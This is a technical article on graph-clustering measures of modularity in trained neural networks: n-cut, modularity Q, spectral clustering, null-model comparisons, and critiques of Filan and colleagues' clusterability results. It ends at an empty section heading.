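# Graph-clustering measures of modularity inside trained neural networks

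## Modules as clusters in a graph: the scores and their comparisons

Modularity in a neural network is the degree to which its parts divide into groups, called modules, whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network. Engineers deliberately build most complicated machines from modules so that they can test or replace one piece without disrupting the others. Ordinary neural networks are not designed this way. Training adjusts all the connections together to reduce the whole network's errors on some task. Since about 2020, researchers have used tools from network science to test whether networks trained as one piece nevertheless contain nearly separable subsystems. They represent the network as a graph, run a clustering algorithm on it, and compare the resulting score with the scores of randomised graphs.

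### Near-decomposability

The idea behind the search comes from the economist Herbert Simon. He illustrated it with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between the rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at widely different temperatures. After some hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building has an even temperature.

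*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) draws two general properties from cases like this one. Over a short time, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, each subsystem depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. In the building, once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

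If a table gives the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number, epsilon. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had shown that one can treat such a system as a set of independent subsystems, one per block, plus a small aggregate system with one variable per block.

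The definition of near-decomposability deliberately leaves open how small epsilon must be. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) derives how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks themselves, so near-decomposability comes in degrees. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (Meyer and Wessell, 2010) turns the theory into a clustering method and measures the coupling as the share of the table's total that lies outside the diagonal blocks. It sets no threshold for this share, and a value is meaningful only in comparison with the values for other divisions or other matrices.

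Simon thought the property was rare among all conceivable systems but common among natural ones. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are constantly interrupted by the telephone. The first loses the whole unfinished watch at every interruption, while the second builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. On this account, complex natural systems tend to be made of stable subassemblies because those are the ones that have had time to evolve.

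It is doubtful how far the story applies to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from a complete network with random connections and changes all of them slightly at each step, rather than joining finished parts. So there is no strong reason to expect modules. Whether they appear matters a good deal, because Simon also suspected that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape human understanding.

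### From a network to a graph

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron, each neuron receives the activations of the previous layer and passes its own to the next.

Some common additions to training affect the weights in ways that matter for clustering:

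- Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which removes those connections.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step.
- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute sizes to the error that training reduces, and so drives many weights to zero.
- An L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares, which shrinks large weights most.

In a weight graph, each neuron is a node, and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between its two neurons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) built their graphs this way in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, counting the input pixels and the outputs as nodes too. They scored trained networks with the n-cut described below and compared them with shuffled copies. A weight graph can be built without data, but it omits the signs of the weights, the direction in which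 signals travel, and the biases.

Another weakness appears in networks that use the rectifier, a popular neuron function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights coming into such a neuron, along with its bias, and halving all the weights going out changes the weight graph but not what the network computes. Some of the information in a weight graph therefore has no bearing on the network's behaviour.

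An activation graph is instead built from the neurons' activations on many inputs. The edge between two neurons is heavy when their activations vary together. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) used the absolute covariance as one of several measures of this. To compute it, one multiplies the two neurons' deviations from their own averages on each input, averages the products over the inputs, and drops the sign. The paper also used a normalised version, which divides by the neurons' own variability so that a few very active neurons cannot dominate the result. An activation graph can join two neurons in the same layer, which have no direct connection, and it changes with the choice of inputs.

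A small weight graph can show how the scores work. It has two input neurons, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d. The weights a–c and b–d are 0.9, and the weights a–d and b–c are 0.1. By eye, the modules are {a, c} and {b, d}.

### Two scores for a division

The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. In the small graph every node has degree 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The volume of a group of nodes, vol(X), is the sum of their degrees, so {a, c} has volume 2. Write W(X) for the total weight of the edges that lead out of the group X. For a division into k groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

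n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Each term in the n-cut is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. Two edges of weight 0.1 lead out of {a, c}, so its term is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The other group's term is also 0.1, and the two sum to an n-cut of 0.2.

The division by volume is there for a reason. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains that if one simply looks for the lightest set of edges to cut, the answer is often to slice a single weakly attached node off the graph. That node sends all its weight out of its own group, so its term in the n-cut is 1, and the trick stops paying. (Her general formula also carries a factor of one half, which Filan and colleagues leave out. Anyone comparing n-cuts between papers should check which version they have.)

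Modularity Q comes from Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Let eᵢ be the share of the graph's whole edge weight that lies inside group i, and aᵢ the group's share of the whole volume. If edges fell without regard to the groups, one would expect a share aᵢ² inside group i. Q is the surplus, summed over the groups:

Q = (e₁ − a₁²) + … + (eₖ − aₖ²)

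In the small graph, edges inside groups have 1.8 of the total edge weight of 2.0, a share of 0.9. Each group holds half the volume, so the share expected by chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Q is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A Q of 0 means the grouping is no better than chance, and the maximum is 1. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong communities (clusters) typically have values between about 0.3 and 0.7.

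Q subtracts the expected weight because a good division should have fewer edges between its groups than expected, not merely few. *Modularity and community structure in networks* makes this argument and sets the expected weight between two nodes to the product of their degrees divided by twice the total edge weight. This baseline is flawed for neural networks because it allows edges between any two nodes, while a multi-layer perceptron has edges only between adjacent layers. For example, the expected weight between the inputs a and b is 0.25, though the architecture allows no edge there. The flaw happens to do no harm in the small graph, because each group has one neuron from each layer, but a group mostly within one layer would get a lower Q than it deserved.

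The two scores are close relatives. Let cᵢ stand for W(Xᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ), the share of group i's edge weight that leaves it. What stays inside is then eᵢ = aᵢ(1 − cᵢ), and so

Q = 1 − (a₁c₁ + … + aₖcₖ) − (a₁² + … + aₖ²)

If all k groups have the same volume, every aᵢ is 1/k. The first bracket becomes the n-cut divided by k, and the second becomes k terms of 1/k², which is 1/k:

Q = 1 − (n-cut)/k − 1/k

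With k = 2 and an n-cut of 0.2, the formula gives Q = 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, as before. Q is zero when the n-cut equals k − 1, so for twelve equal clusters chance would give an n-cut of 11, out of a possible range of 0 to 12.

The scores can diverge when groups differ in size, because n-cut weights every group equally while Q weights each by its volume. Suppose a handful of neurons has almost no connection to the rest of the network. If they form their own group, that group contributes nearly 0 to the n-cut, where a typical group might contribute 0.9. The n-cut therefore falls noticeably, while Q hardly changes.

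### How the algorithms find the clusters

Both scores measure the quality of a given division of the graph. Finding the best division is hard because the number of possibilities grows very rapidly with the number of nodes. Minimising the n-cut is NP-hard, and no known exact method for such problems is fast in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem and converts the solution into a division.

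It starts from the table A of edge weights and the table D, which has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From these it forms the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, and the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹L. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, here one per node, that the matrix merely stretches; the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

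1. Compute the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Give every node k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
3. Group the resulting points with k-means, a simple routine that places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. Treat the groups of points as the clusters, and compute their n-cut.

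Spectral clustering works because eigenvectors of the Laplacian with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to nodes that share heavy edges. The Laplacian gives an energy to any list of numbers, one per node. This energy is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue has low energy for its size, so its numbers can't differ much across heavy edges. If a graph consists of k connected pieces with no edges between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, and all the nodes of a piece land on the same point. Weak edges between the pieces raise those eigenvalues and spread the points slightly, but k-means can still separate the pieces.

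For two clusters, one can write any division as a list f with two values, one per cluster, chosen so that the energy of f is exactly proportional to the n-cut. Finding the best such list is hard. If f may take any values, the problem becomes easy, and the solution is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue can never exceed the lowest possible n-cut, because loosening a restriction cannot make the optimum worse.

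In the four-neuron graph the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 is constant. The eigenvector for 0.2 is +1 on a and c and −1 on b and d, so the algorithm finds the visible modules. Since their n-cut is also 0.2, no other division into two can have a lower n-cut.

Spectral clustering seldom works this well on larger graphs. Von Luxburg attributes its popularity mostly to the ease of the linear algebra, and warns that its solutions are not guaranteed to be good. She describes ladder-shaped graphs on which a closely related method, which measures clusters by their number of nodes, cuts lengthwise through many rungs when cutting two edges would have been enough. The n-cut reported in a research paper is therefore the best that one algorithm found, and the true minimum may be lower.

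Researchers who use Q generally use community detection, which does not need the number of clusters in advance. The Louvain algorithm, from 2008, starts with each node in its own cluster. It visits the nodes one at a time and moves each into whichever neighbouring cluster raises Q most. When no move raises Q, it collapses each cluster into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Louvain sometimes returns a cluster whose members are not connected to each other. The Leiden algorithm, from 2019, prevents this with an extra step that can split clusters before collapsing them.

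An undivided graph has a Q of zero, so a search for the highest Q can leave the graph whole if no division scores above zero. By contrast, spectral clustering with k set to 12 returns twelve clusters whatever the graph looks like.

### N-cut as a random walk

N-cut can also be interpreted in terms of probability, which connects it to Simon's building. A walker at a node steps along one of that node's edges, chosen with probability proportional to the edge's weight. From node a, the walker goes to c nine times in ten and to d one time in ten.

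The walker now starts in one of the k clusters, chosen with equal probability, on a node chosen within it with probability proportional to its degree. If the cluster is X, the chance that the next step leaves it is W(X)/vol(X). Averaged over the clusters, this chance is the n-cut divided by k. For the four neurons, it is 0.2/2, or 10%. Filan and colleagues give this interpretation in an appendix, and it is the easiest way to make sense of a reported n-cut. For example, an n-cut of 9 with twelve clusters means that the next step has, on average, a 75% chance of leaving the cluster.

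The idea goes back to Meilă and Shi (2001), who treated the similarities between items as flows in a random walk in *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation* and proved that the normalised-cut method follows from this view. The walk's step probabilities form the matrix P = D⁻¹A, and the normalised Laplacian is the identity matrix minus P. Eigenvalues near 0 in the Laplacian therefore correspond to eigenvalues near 1 in P, which belong to the patterns that fade most slowly as the walk continues.

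List the nodes cluster by cluster, and a low n-cut means that P has nearly all its weight in blocks along the diagonal. This is the nearly decomposable matrix of Ando and Simon, with neurons for cubicles, clusters for rooms and probability in place of heat. With the nodes in the order a, c, b, d, the small network gives:

| From | to a | to c | to b | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
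| c | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| d | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Meyer and Wessell's coupling measure is 0.1 here because a tenth of the table's total lies outside the two diagonal blocks. The measure equals the n-cut divided by k whenever the clusters have equal volumes. The walker also moves slowly between clusters. The chance of finding it in its starting cluster after t steps is (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, which is 0.9 after one step, 0.82 after two and about 0.55 after ten.

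The parallel with Simon's building is limited because heat moves back and forth through the building according to his matrix, while signals in a multi-layer perceptron go through each layer once, in one direction, and pass through a nonlinear function on the way. The walker can turn back, but it is only a device for reading the graph. Simon's conclusion that subsystems behave almost independently in the short run follows from the building's dynamics, so a low n-cut in a neural network's weight graph is not enough to support the same conclusion about the network. To learn whether the clusters do separate work, researchers have to interfere with them, usually by ablation, which means switching off chosen neurons and measuring how the output degrades.

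### Why a raw score proves little

Clustering algorithms find clusters even in graphs that have none. Newman and Girvan noted in 2004 that their algorithm always produced some division, even of completely random networks. That same year, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed by calculation and simulation, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, that random graphs have modularity too. Edges placed at random bunch together in some places by chance, and an algorithm that searches a vast number of divisions will find divisions that score well because of this. The chance level built into Q does not correct for the search, because it is the level expected for a division fixed beforehand, and the reported division is the highest-scoring one the search found.

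A graph without communities can score well even when chance plays no part. In a ring of 100 nodes, each joined to its two neighbours by edges of weight 1, every node is in the same position, so there are no natural communities. If the ring is divided into ten arcs of ten nodes, each arc has volume 20 and the edges leaving it have total weight 2. This is a tenth of its volume, so the formula for equal volumes gives Q = 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, above the range that Newman and Girvan found typical of real communities. Sparse graphs are prone to this problem, which is a concern for pruned networks because pruning makes a graph sparse.

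Q can also miss clear communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this resolution limit in 2007, and it follows from the definition of Q. If two clusters with volumes v and u are joined by edges of total weight w, in a graph with total edge weight m, merging them raises Q whenever w is greater than vu/(2m). As the rest of the graph grows and the two clusters stay the same, this threshold approaches zero, so eventually even a very weak link between them is enough for merging to raise Q.

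The usual illustration is a ring of 30 cliques, each with five nodes all joined to one another, and with a single edge from each clique to the next. Treating each clique as a community gives a Q of about 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques into pairs gives 0.888, so maximizing Q favours the pairs over the correct grouping. One should expect the same problem in large networks with many small modules.

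A partial remedy is to multiply the expected share by a resolution parameter, usually written γ, so that each cluster contributes eᵢ − γaᵢ². Values above 1 favour smaller clusters, and in the ring of cliques any value above about 1.36 gives the correct clusters. But the researcher has to choose γ, and the number of clusters partly reflects that choice. The same is true of k in spectral clustering.

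### Null models

A score therefore has to be compared with a null model, which is a population of randomised networks or graphs. The result of the comparison depends on which properties the randomisation preserves.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a better score than the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | The architecture and the recipe for starting weights | Training made the network more clusterable |
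| Within-layer shuffle | The set of weights in each layer | The arrangement of the weights matters, beyond their sizes |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each node's degree | The clusters are more than a by-product of some nodes having more connections than others |
| Random groups of equal size | The network itself and the sizes of the clusters | These particular neurons belong together |

Comparing a trained network with its own random starting state is a natural but weak first check, because training changes the distribution of the weights as well as their arrangement. Training can leave a few large weights among many near zero, and Filan and colleagues point out that any unevenness in the weights can by itself make a graph clusterable. They therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is how low the network's n-cut is, from relative clusterability, which is how low it is compared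 with the n-cuts of copies whose weights have been shuffled within each layer. They report relative clusterability as a p-value, which estimates how often a shuffled copy has an n-cut at least as low as the network's, and as a Z-score, which is the distance in standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the shuffled copies' average.

In a pruned network, an ordinary shuffle also moves the zeros, which changes the pattern of surviving connections. The group's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), added a stricter version that shuffles only the non-zero weights. This keeps the pattern fixed, so any remaining difference from the shuffled networks must come from where the strong connections are.

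Degree-preserving rewiring typically picks two edges at random and swaps their ends, repeatedly, so that every node keeps the same number of edges. Random groups of equal size are instead used after clustering, chiefly in ablation tests. If switching off a cluster of 40 neurons harms the network no differently from switching off 40 randomly chosen neurons, the result doesn't support calling the cluster a functional unit.

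The four-neuron network shows how much the choice of null model can matter. There are six ways to place two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1 on its four edges. In two of them, the strong weights join separate pairs of neurons, and the n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, both strong weights meet at one neuron, and the best division separates the weakly connected neuron from the other three, for an n-cut of about 1.05. So a third of all shuffles have the same n-cut as the original, which lies only 1.4 standard deviations below the average. The test cannot confirm the modules, even though they are clear, because a network this small has too few arrangements for a low n-cut to be unusual.

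A network twice that size has four inputs and four hidden neurons, split into two modules of two inputs and two hidden neurons each, with weights of 0.9 inside the modules and 0.1 between them. Its n-cut is again 0.2. Only 18 of the 12,870 ways to place the weights reach that score, or one in 715, so the network easily passes a shuffle test. But every neuron in it has the same degree, and only 90 of the placements share that feature. The same 18 placements make up one in five of those 90, so the score is not statistically significant when compared only with them.

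## Image classifiers clustered by their weights

Filan and colleagues began with small networks that sort pictures into ten classes. Their first paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, divided multi-layer perceptrons into four clusters and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The 2021 paper superseded it. It used twelve clusters and usually 50 shuffles, and added convolutional networks, including six large ones that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. In his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) restates these experiments and is more open about one weakness of the measure.

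The results depend heavily on each network's training. Some networks had clearly lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, some had much higher ones, and the deepest networks had almost equal ones.

### Building the graphs

The standard perceptron had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, then four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. That makes 1,818 nodes and about 400,000 edges. The group trained it on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, or on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing in the same format. Training ran for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then for another 20 in which pruning gradually increased the share of weights removed from 50% to 90%. If pruning removed all of a neuron's connections, the group left that neuron out of the graph.

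The group used pruning, which is not a routine part of training, because pressure to limit the number of connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biological networks.

The group trained five networks in each of four ways: with no additions, with dropout that switched off half the neurons at each step, with an L1 penalty, and with an L2 penalty. They clustered each network just before pruning and again at the end. All reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 87 to 89% on Fashion-MNIST, so failure to learn the task doesn't explain differences in their clustering.

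A convolutional network needs a different graph because its layers consist of channels, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. To compute a channel, the network slides a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, over each channel of the previous layer and adds up the results. Each pair of channels in neighbouring layers therefore has its own grid. Filan and colleagues made each channel a node, leaving out the input and the ordinary layers at the end of the network. They set the weight of the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute weights in the grid. Using the root of the summed squares instead gave much the same results.

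Many such networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to how much its values vary. The group multiplied this rescaling into the edge weights. To make a shuffled copy, they kept each grid whole and changed which two channels it connected.

With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible estimated p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, which occurs when the network's n-cut is lower than those of all 50 shuffles. For the ImageNet networks, the group made 100 shuffles. They also restarted the k-means step 100 times instead of the usual ten, because the clustering of these large graphs was less stable.

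### Pruning, dropout and the two penalties

The table gives n-cuts for twelve clusters. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the n-cut divided by twelve, which is the chance that a random walker's next step leaves its cluster.

| Network | N-cut after training | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Chance of leaving, trained / shuffled |
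|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% / 85% |
| MNIST perceptron, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% / 77% |
| MNIST perceptron, pruned, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% / 23% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG, unpruned | 8.19 | 3.82 | 68% / 32% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% / 67% |
| ImageNet VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% / 68% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34% / 35% |
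| ImageNet Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24% / 24% |

Ordinary training on MNIST changed the perceptrons' n-cuts little. They were between 10.2 and 10.4 with random starting weights and averaged 10.02 after training. Shuffled copies, which have the trained network's weights in random places, had an n-cut of 10.17. The sizes of the weights therefore explain nearly half of the small fall, and their arrangement explains the rest.

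Pruning had a larger effect, lowering the average cut value for MNIST perceptrons without dropout to 8.88. Much of this drop, too, comes from sparsity, because removing nine tenths of a graph's edges lowers the cut values wherever the remaining edges lie. But the shuffled networks still had higher values than the trained ones.

The stricter shuffle moves only the surviving weights and leaves the zeros in place, which separates the effect of where the connections are from the effect of how strong they are. In the pruned perceptrons that Filan presents as representative, these stricter copies had lower n-cuts than ordinary shuffles. So the pattern of surviving connections is somewhat clustered, and pruning tends to remove connections between clusters. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the stronger surviving weights also tend to lie inside clusters. With dropout, the gap between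 the two kinds of shuffle was much wider.

Dropout further lowered the n-cut of pruned MNIST perceptrons, from 8.88 to 8.35, and also lowered it relative to the shuffled networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had already described this effect as unexpected. Because dropout randomly removes neurons during training, it would seem to favor neurons that rely a little on many others, which should blur any clusters. It is still unclear why the opposite happens.

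An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many at or near zero, while an L2 penalty mainly restrains the large ones. Before pruning, both penalties lowered the perceptrons' n-cuts. After pruning, they did not, and the penalised networks also compared worse with their shuffled versions.

The perceptron results carried over only partly to convolutional networks. In a small network with three layers of 64 channels, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, pruning did not improve clusterability relative to shuffled networks. An L1 penalty lowered the n-cut but did not improve relative clusterability. An L2 penalty improved both, but only before pruning.

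The CIFAR-10 networks were a version of VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers. Most were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The exceptions were pruned networks trained with dropout, with or without an L2 penalty. Pruning and dropout without the L2 penalty gave the table's largest gap in favour of a trained network, 6.34 against 7.98 for the shuffled versions. Dropout is standard for this network but pruning isn't, so the result is weak evidence about the VGG networks people normally use.

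### Why some shuffled copies score so low

In two rows of the table, shuffling the weights lowers the n-cut, which at first seems to imply, implausibly, that random rearrangement produced better modules. The n-cut falls from 10.06 to 2.72 for a pruned L1 perceptron and from 8.19 to 3.82 for the unpruned CIFAR-10 network.

The likely explanation is that these networks have heavy-tailed weights, meaning a few very large ones and many small ones. Suppose a shuffle puts a weight of 1 between two hidden neurons whose other weights are all tiny. In a perceptron pruned to a tenth of its connections, a hidden neuron keeps about 50. If each of the two neurons has 50 other edges of weight 0.001, the total weight leaving the pair is 0.1 and the pair's volume is 2.1. The pair's term in the n-cut is then about 0.05, compared with 0.7 or 0.8 for a typical cluster in these networks.

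Spectral clustering has to return twelve clusters and readily finds such pairs. If nine of the twelve are isolated pairs, together they add less than 0.5 to the n-cut. If the other three clusters divide the rest of the network no better than chance, they add about 2. The total is then only about 2.4, even though hardly any of the network has been usefully divided.

A large weight into a neuron is useful only if the neuron also has a large weight out, because otherwise the signal goes no further. The large weights of a trained network should therefore form paths from the pixels to the outputs, and connected paths are harder to separate from the rest of the network without cutting a lot of weight. Shuffling the weights breaks these paths, so the L1 network's poor result against its shuffles is only weak evidence that training made it less modular. The shuffles' low scores are also no evidence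 that they contain modules.

Filan and colleagues found a related problem in some trained networks. Perceptrons trained with an L2 penalty occasionally had an n-cut close to zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. An L2 penalty can disconnect neurons that contribute nothing to the output, since nothing opposes the shrinking of their weights.

When this happened, the group retrained the network until its n-cut was well above zero, because they thought the near-zero score did not describe most of the network. This is reasonable, but it means they replaced some networks after seeing their scores. Filan describes no similar filter for the shuffled copies. The replacements make the L2 networks look less clusterable than they otherwise would, so they can't have inflated the main finding, but they do make the L2 averages hard to interpret.

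### Depth and the number of clusters

ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have the lowest n-cuts in the table for trained networks, but their shuffled versions have n-cuts almost as low. Nearly all of the difference between these networks and the perceptrons must therefore come from the architecture and the sizes of the weights, which shuffling preserves. Filan and colleagues attributed Inception-V3's low n-cut to its architecture. The dissertation omits this explanation, though the shuffled results support it.

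Depth alone can produce a low score, even if no neuron connects more strongly to some neurons in a neighbouring layer than to others. Suppose a chain of 48 equally wide layers, with one unit of total weight between every two neighbouring layers, is cut into twelve blocks of four consecutive layers. Each of the ten middle blocks has a volume of eight units, two of which connect it to neighbouring blocks, so it adds 2/8, or 0.25, to the n-cut. Each of the two end blocks has a volume of seven units, one of which connects it to its neighbour, so it adds 1/7. The n-cut is 10 × 0.25 + 2 × 1/7, or about 2.8, which is slightly below the score of Inception-V3.

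These blocks have most of their edge weight inside them, but they aren't modules in any interesting sense. Every signal has to go through all twelve in order, so removing one would stop the others from working. The shuffle test is good at exposing this kind of cluster because shuffling weights within layers doesn't change the total weight between layers, so the n-cut of any division into whole layers stays the same.

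It probably also explains an odd result about the number of clusters. To check that the choice of twelve was not decisive, the group trained ten pruned perceptrons in each of four conditions (MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with or without dropout) and clustered them with other values of k, using 320 shuffles each. The MNIST networks with dropout gave these averages:

| Clusters (k) | N-cut after training | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Chance of leaving, trained |
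|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0 of 10 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 | 46% |
| 7 | 4.222 | 4.712 | 10 of 10 | 60% |
| 10 | 6.688 | 7.421 | 10 of 10 | 67% |

With four, seven or ten clusters, nearly all the networks in the four conditions had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. The lowest share was seven of ten, for MNIST networks trained without dropout and divided into four clusters. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. Filan conjectures that the findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

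An n-cut of 0.33 for two clusters is far too low for two sets of neurons running side by side through a densely connected network. Cutting the perceptron between its first and second hidden layers gives about this value. Suppose the average weight is the same size in every layer. The inputs and the first hidden layer then form one cluster, with 14% of its edge weight leading outside it, and the later layers form another, with 20% leading outside. The sum is 0.34, close to the reported 0.31 to 0.33. If spectral clustering does make this cut, shuffling weights within layers cannot change the n-cut, so the test has no difference to detect. Any clusters that training produces within the layers appear only when k is large enough that the algorithm has to split layers.

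*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) rules out such crosswise cuts by clustering one layer of weights at a time. It modifies the method of Filan and colleagues to group the neurons on the two sides of a single weight matrix. The score is the share of the squared weight that lies inside clusters, so the largest weights have the most influence. A random grouping into k clusters scores 1/k.

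With two clusters, 60% of the squared weight in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 lay within clusters, against 50% by chance. This share fell as the number of clusters rose. Golechha and colleagues also tried clustering weights by how similarly training updated them, reasoning that weights that change together belong to the same mechanism. This helped somewhat, but they still describe the clusters as "highly enmeshed". They found much the same in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

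They compared their clusters with random groupings of the same weights and did not test whether shuffled weights would cluster less well, so their result does not contradict the perceptron findings. It does suggest that clusters within a single layer are only slightly separated.

### Rescaled neurons

A more basic objection is that rescaling a rectifier neuron changes the weight graph but not the network's behaviour. For example, one can multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10.

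This change can greatly reduce the n-cut. If we apply it to every neuron in the first hidden layer in the two-way division above, the weights from the pixels grow tenfold, and the weights into the second hidden layer, which are the ones the division cuts, shrink to a tenth of their size. The n-cut drops from 0.34 to about 0.026. Judged by the n-cut alone, the network goes from having no notable separation to being almost perfectly separable, though it still computes the same function.

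Filan raises the problem when discussing a training method that directly rewards low n-cuts. Such training would exploit the problem, because cutting edges with weights near zero adds little to the n-cut. The group prevented this by resetting the total size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every training step. For the perceptrons trained in the ordinary way, they built the graphs from the trained weights without adjusting them.

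It is harder to say how much this matters for the ordinary networks. Normal training doesn't reward a low n-cut, so there is no reason to expect it to produce scales that lower the n-cut. An L2 penalty also removes much of the freedom to rescale, because it favours the version of each neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have about the same sum of squares. But a network trained without penalties has no preferred scale, so its n-cut depends partly on its initial weights.

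Comparing the network with shuffled copies does not fully solve this. If a few neurons in a layer have much larger weights than the others for no functional reason, shuffling spreads those weights over the whole layer. The trained network and its copies then differ for reasons unrelated to modules. It would be safer to bring all neurons to a common scale before building the graph. Batch normalisation has a partly similar effect in the convolutional networks, since the group included its rescaling in the edge weights.

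### The dispute over "surprisingly modular"

The first paper was originally titled "Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular". A reading note from 27 March 2020, *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular (2020)*, uses that title and already records that networks trained on CIFAR-10 tended to be less modular than their shuffles. The group later added "Pruned" to the title. The title of the 2021 paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, omits "Surprisingly" and replaces modularity with a narrower term.

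On an online forum, one reader welcomed the change and thought that a scientific title should not report its authors' surprise. The same reader asked whether a fall in n-cut from about 11 to 8 is large, and how a network with an n-cut of 9 compares with one with an n-cut of 5. The reader would have preferred a simpler measure, the share of the graph's total weight that runs between clusters.

When the clusters have similar volumes, that share equals the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. For the pruned MNIST perceptron with dropout, it is 8.35/12, or about 70%. Even in one of the clearest positive results, then, a walker leaves its cluster on seven steps out of ten. The share would be 92% for twelve equal clusters drawn without regard to the edges, and it is 77% for the shuffled copies. Training has therefore lowered it by seven percentage points compared with the same weights in random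 positions. The difference is statistically solid, but the network is still far from Simon's near-decomposability because most of the clusters' connections lead outside them.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest by the researcher Rohin Shah, a reviewer of the 2021 paper praised the design of the experiments but found the results for convolutional networks mixed. The reviewer also noted that the strongest evidence came from pruned networks, although pruning is uncommon in practice. Pruning also seemed close to creating clusterability by definition, since separating groups is largely a matter of removing connections.

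Filan replied that sparse graphs need not be clusterable. Expander graphs, for example, have very few edges but can't be split into large parts without cutting many of them. He granted that these graphs don't have a shape compatible with a neural network, but added that the pruned networks were more clusterable than random networks pruned to the same degree. The comparison with random networks is the stronger argument. It holds for the perceptrons but not for the small convolutional networks, where pruning did not make the networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles.

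Shah himself asked what the right default was for large models. A bigger network offers more possible cuts, so a good one may turn up by chance, and he was unsure what to make of ResNet-50's very good score. Filan answered that the relative scores are meant to address this. He wrote that large convolutional networks probably score better than small ones because they are deeper, and one can cluster a deep network by layer. But they were still more clusterable than their own shuffles, the ResNets by an especially wide margin, so architecture could not be the whole explanation.

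The trained ResNet-50's n-cut is about 60 standard deviations below the mean of its shuffled copies, but the gap is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 12, or half a percentage point in the chance of leaving a cluster. The shuffled copies' n-cuts have a standard deviation of about 0.001 because random differences between shuffles nearly average out in a graph this large, so almost any systematic difference will be significant. VGG-16 has a larger effect, with a gap of 0.41.

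## How the training data changes the clustering

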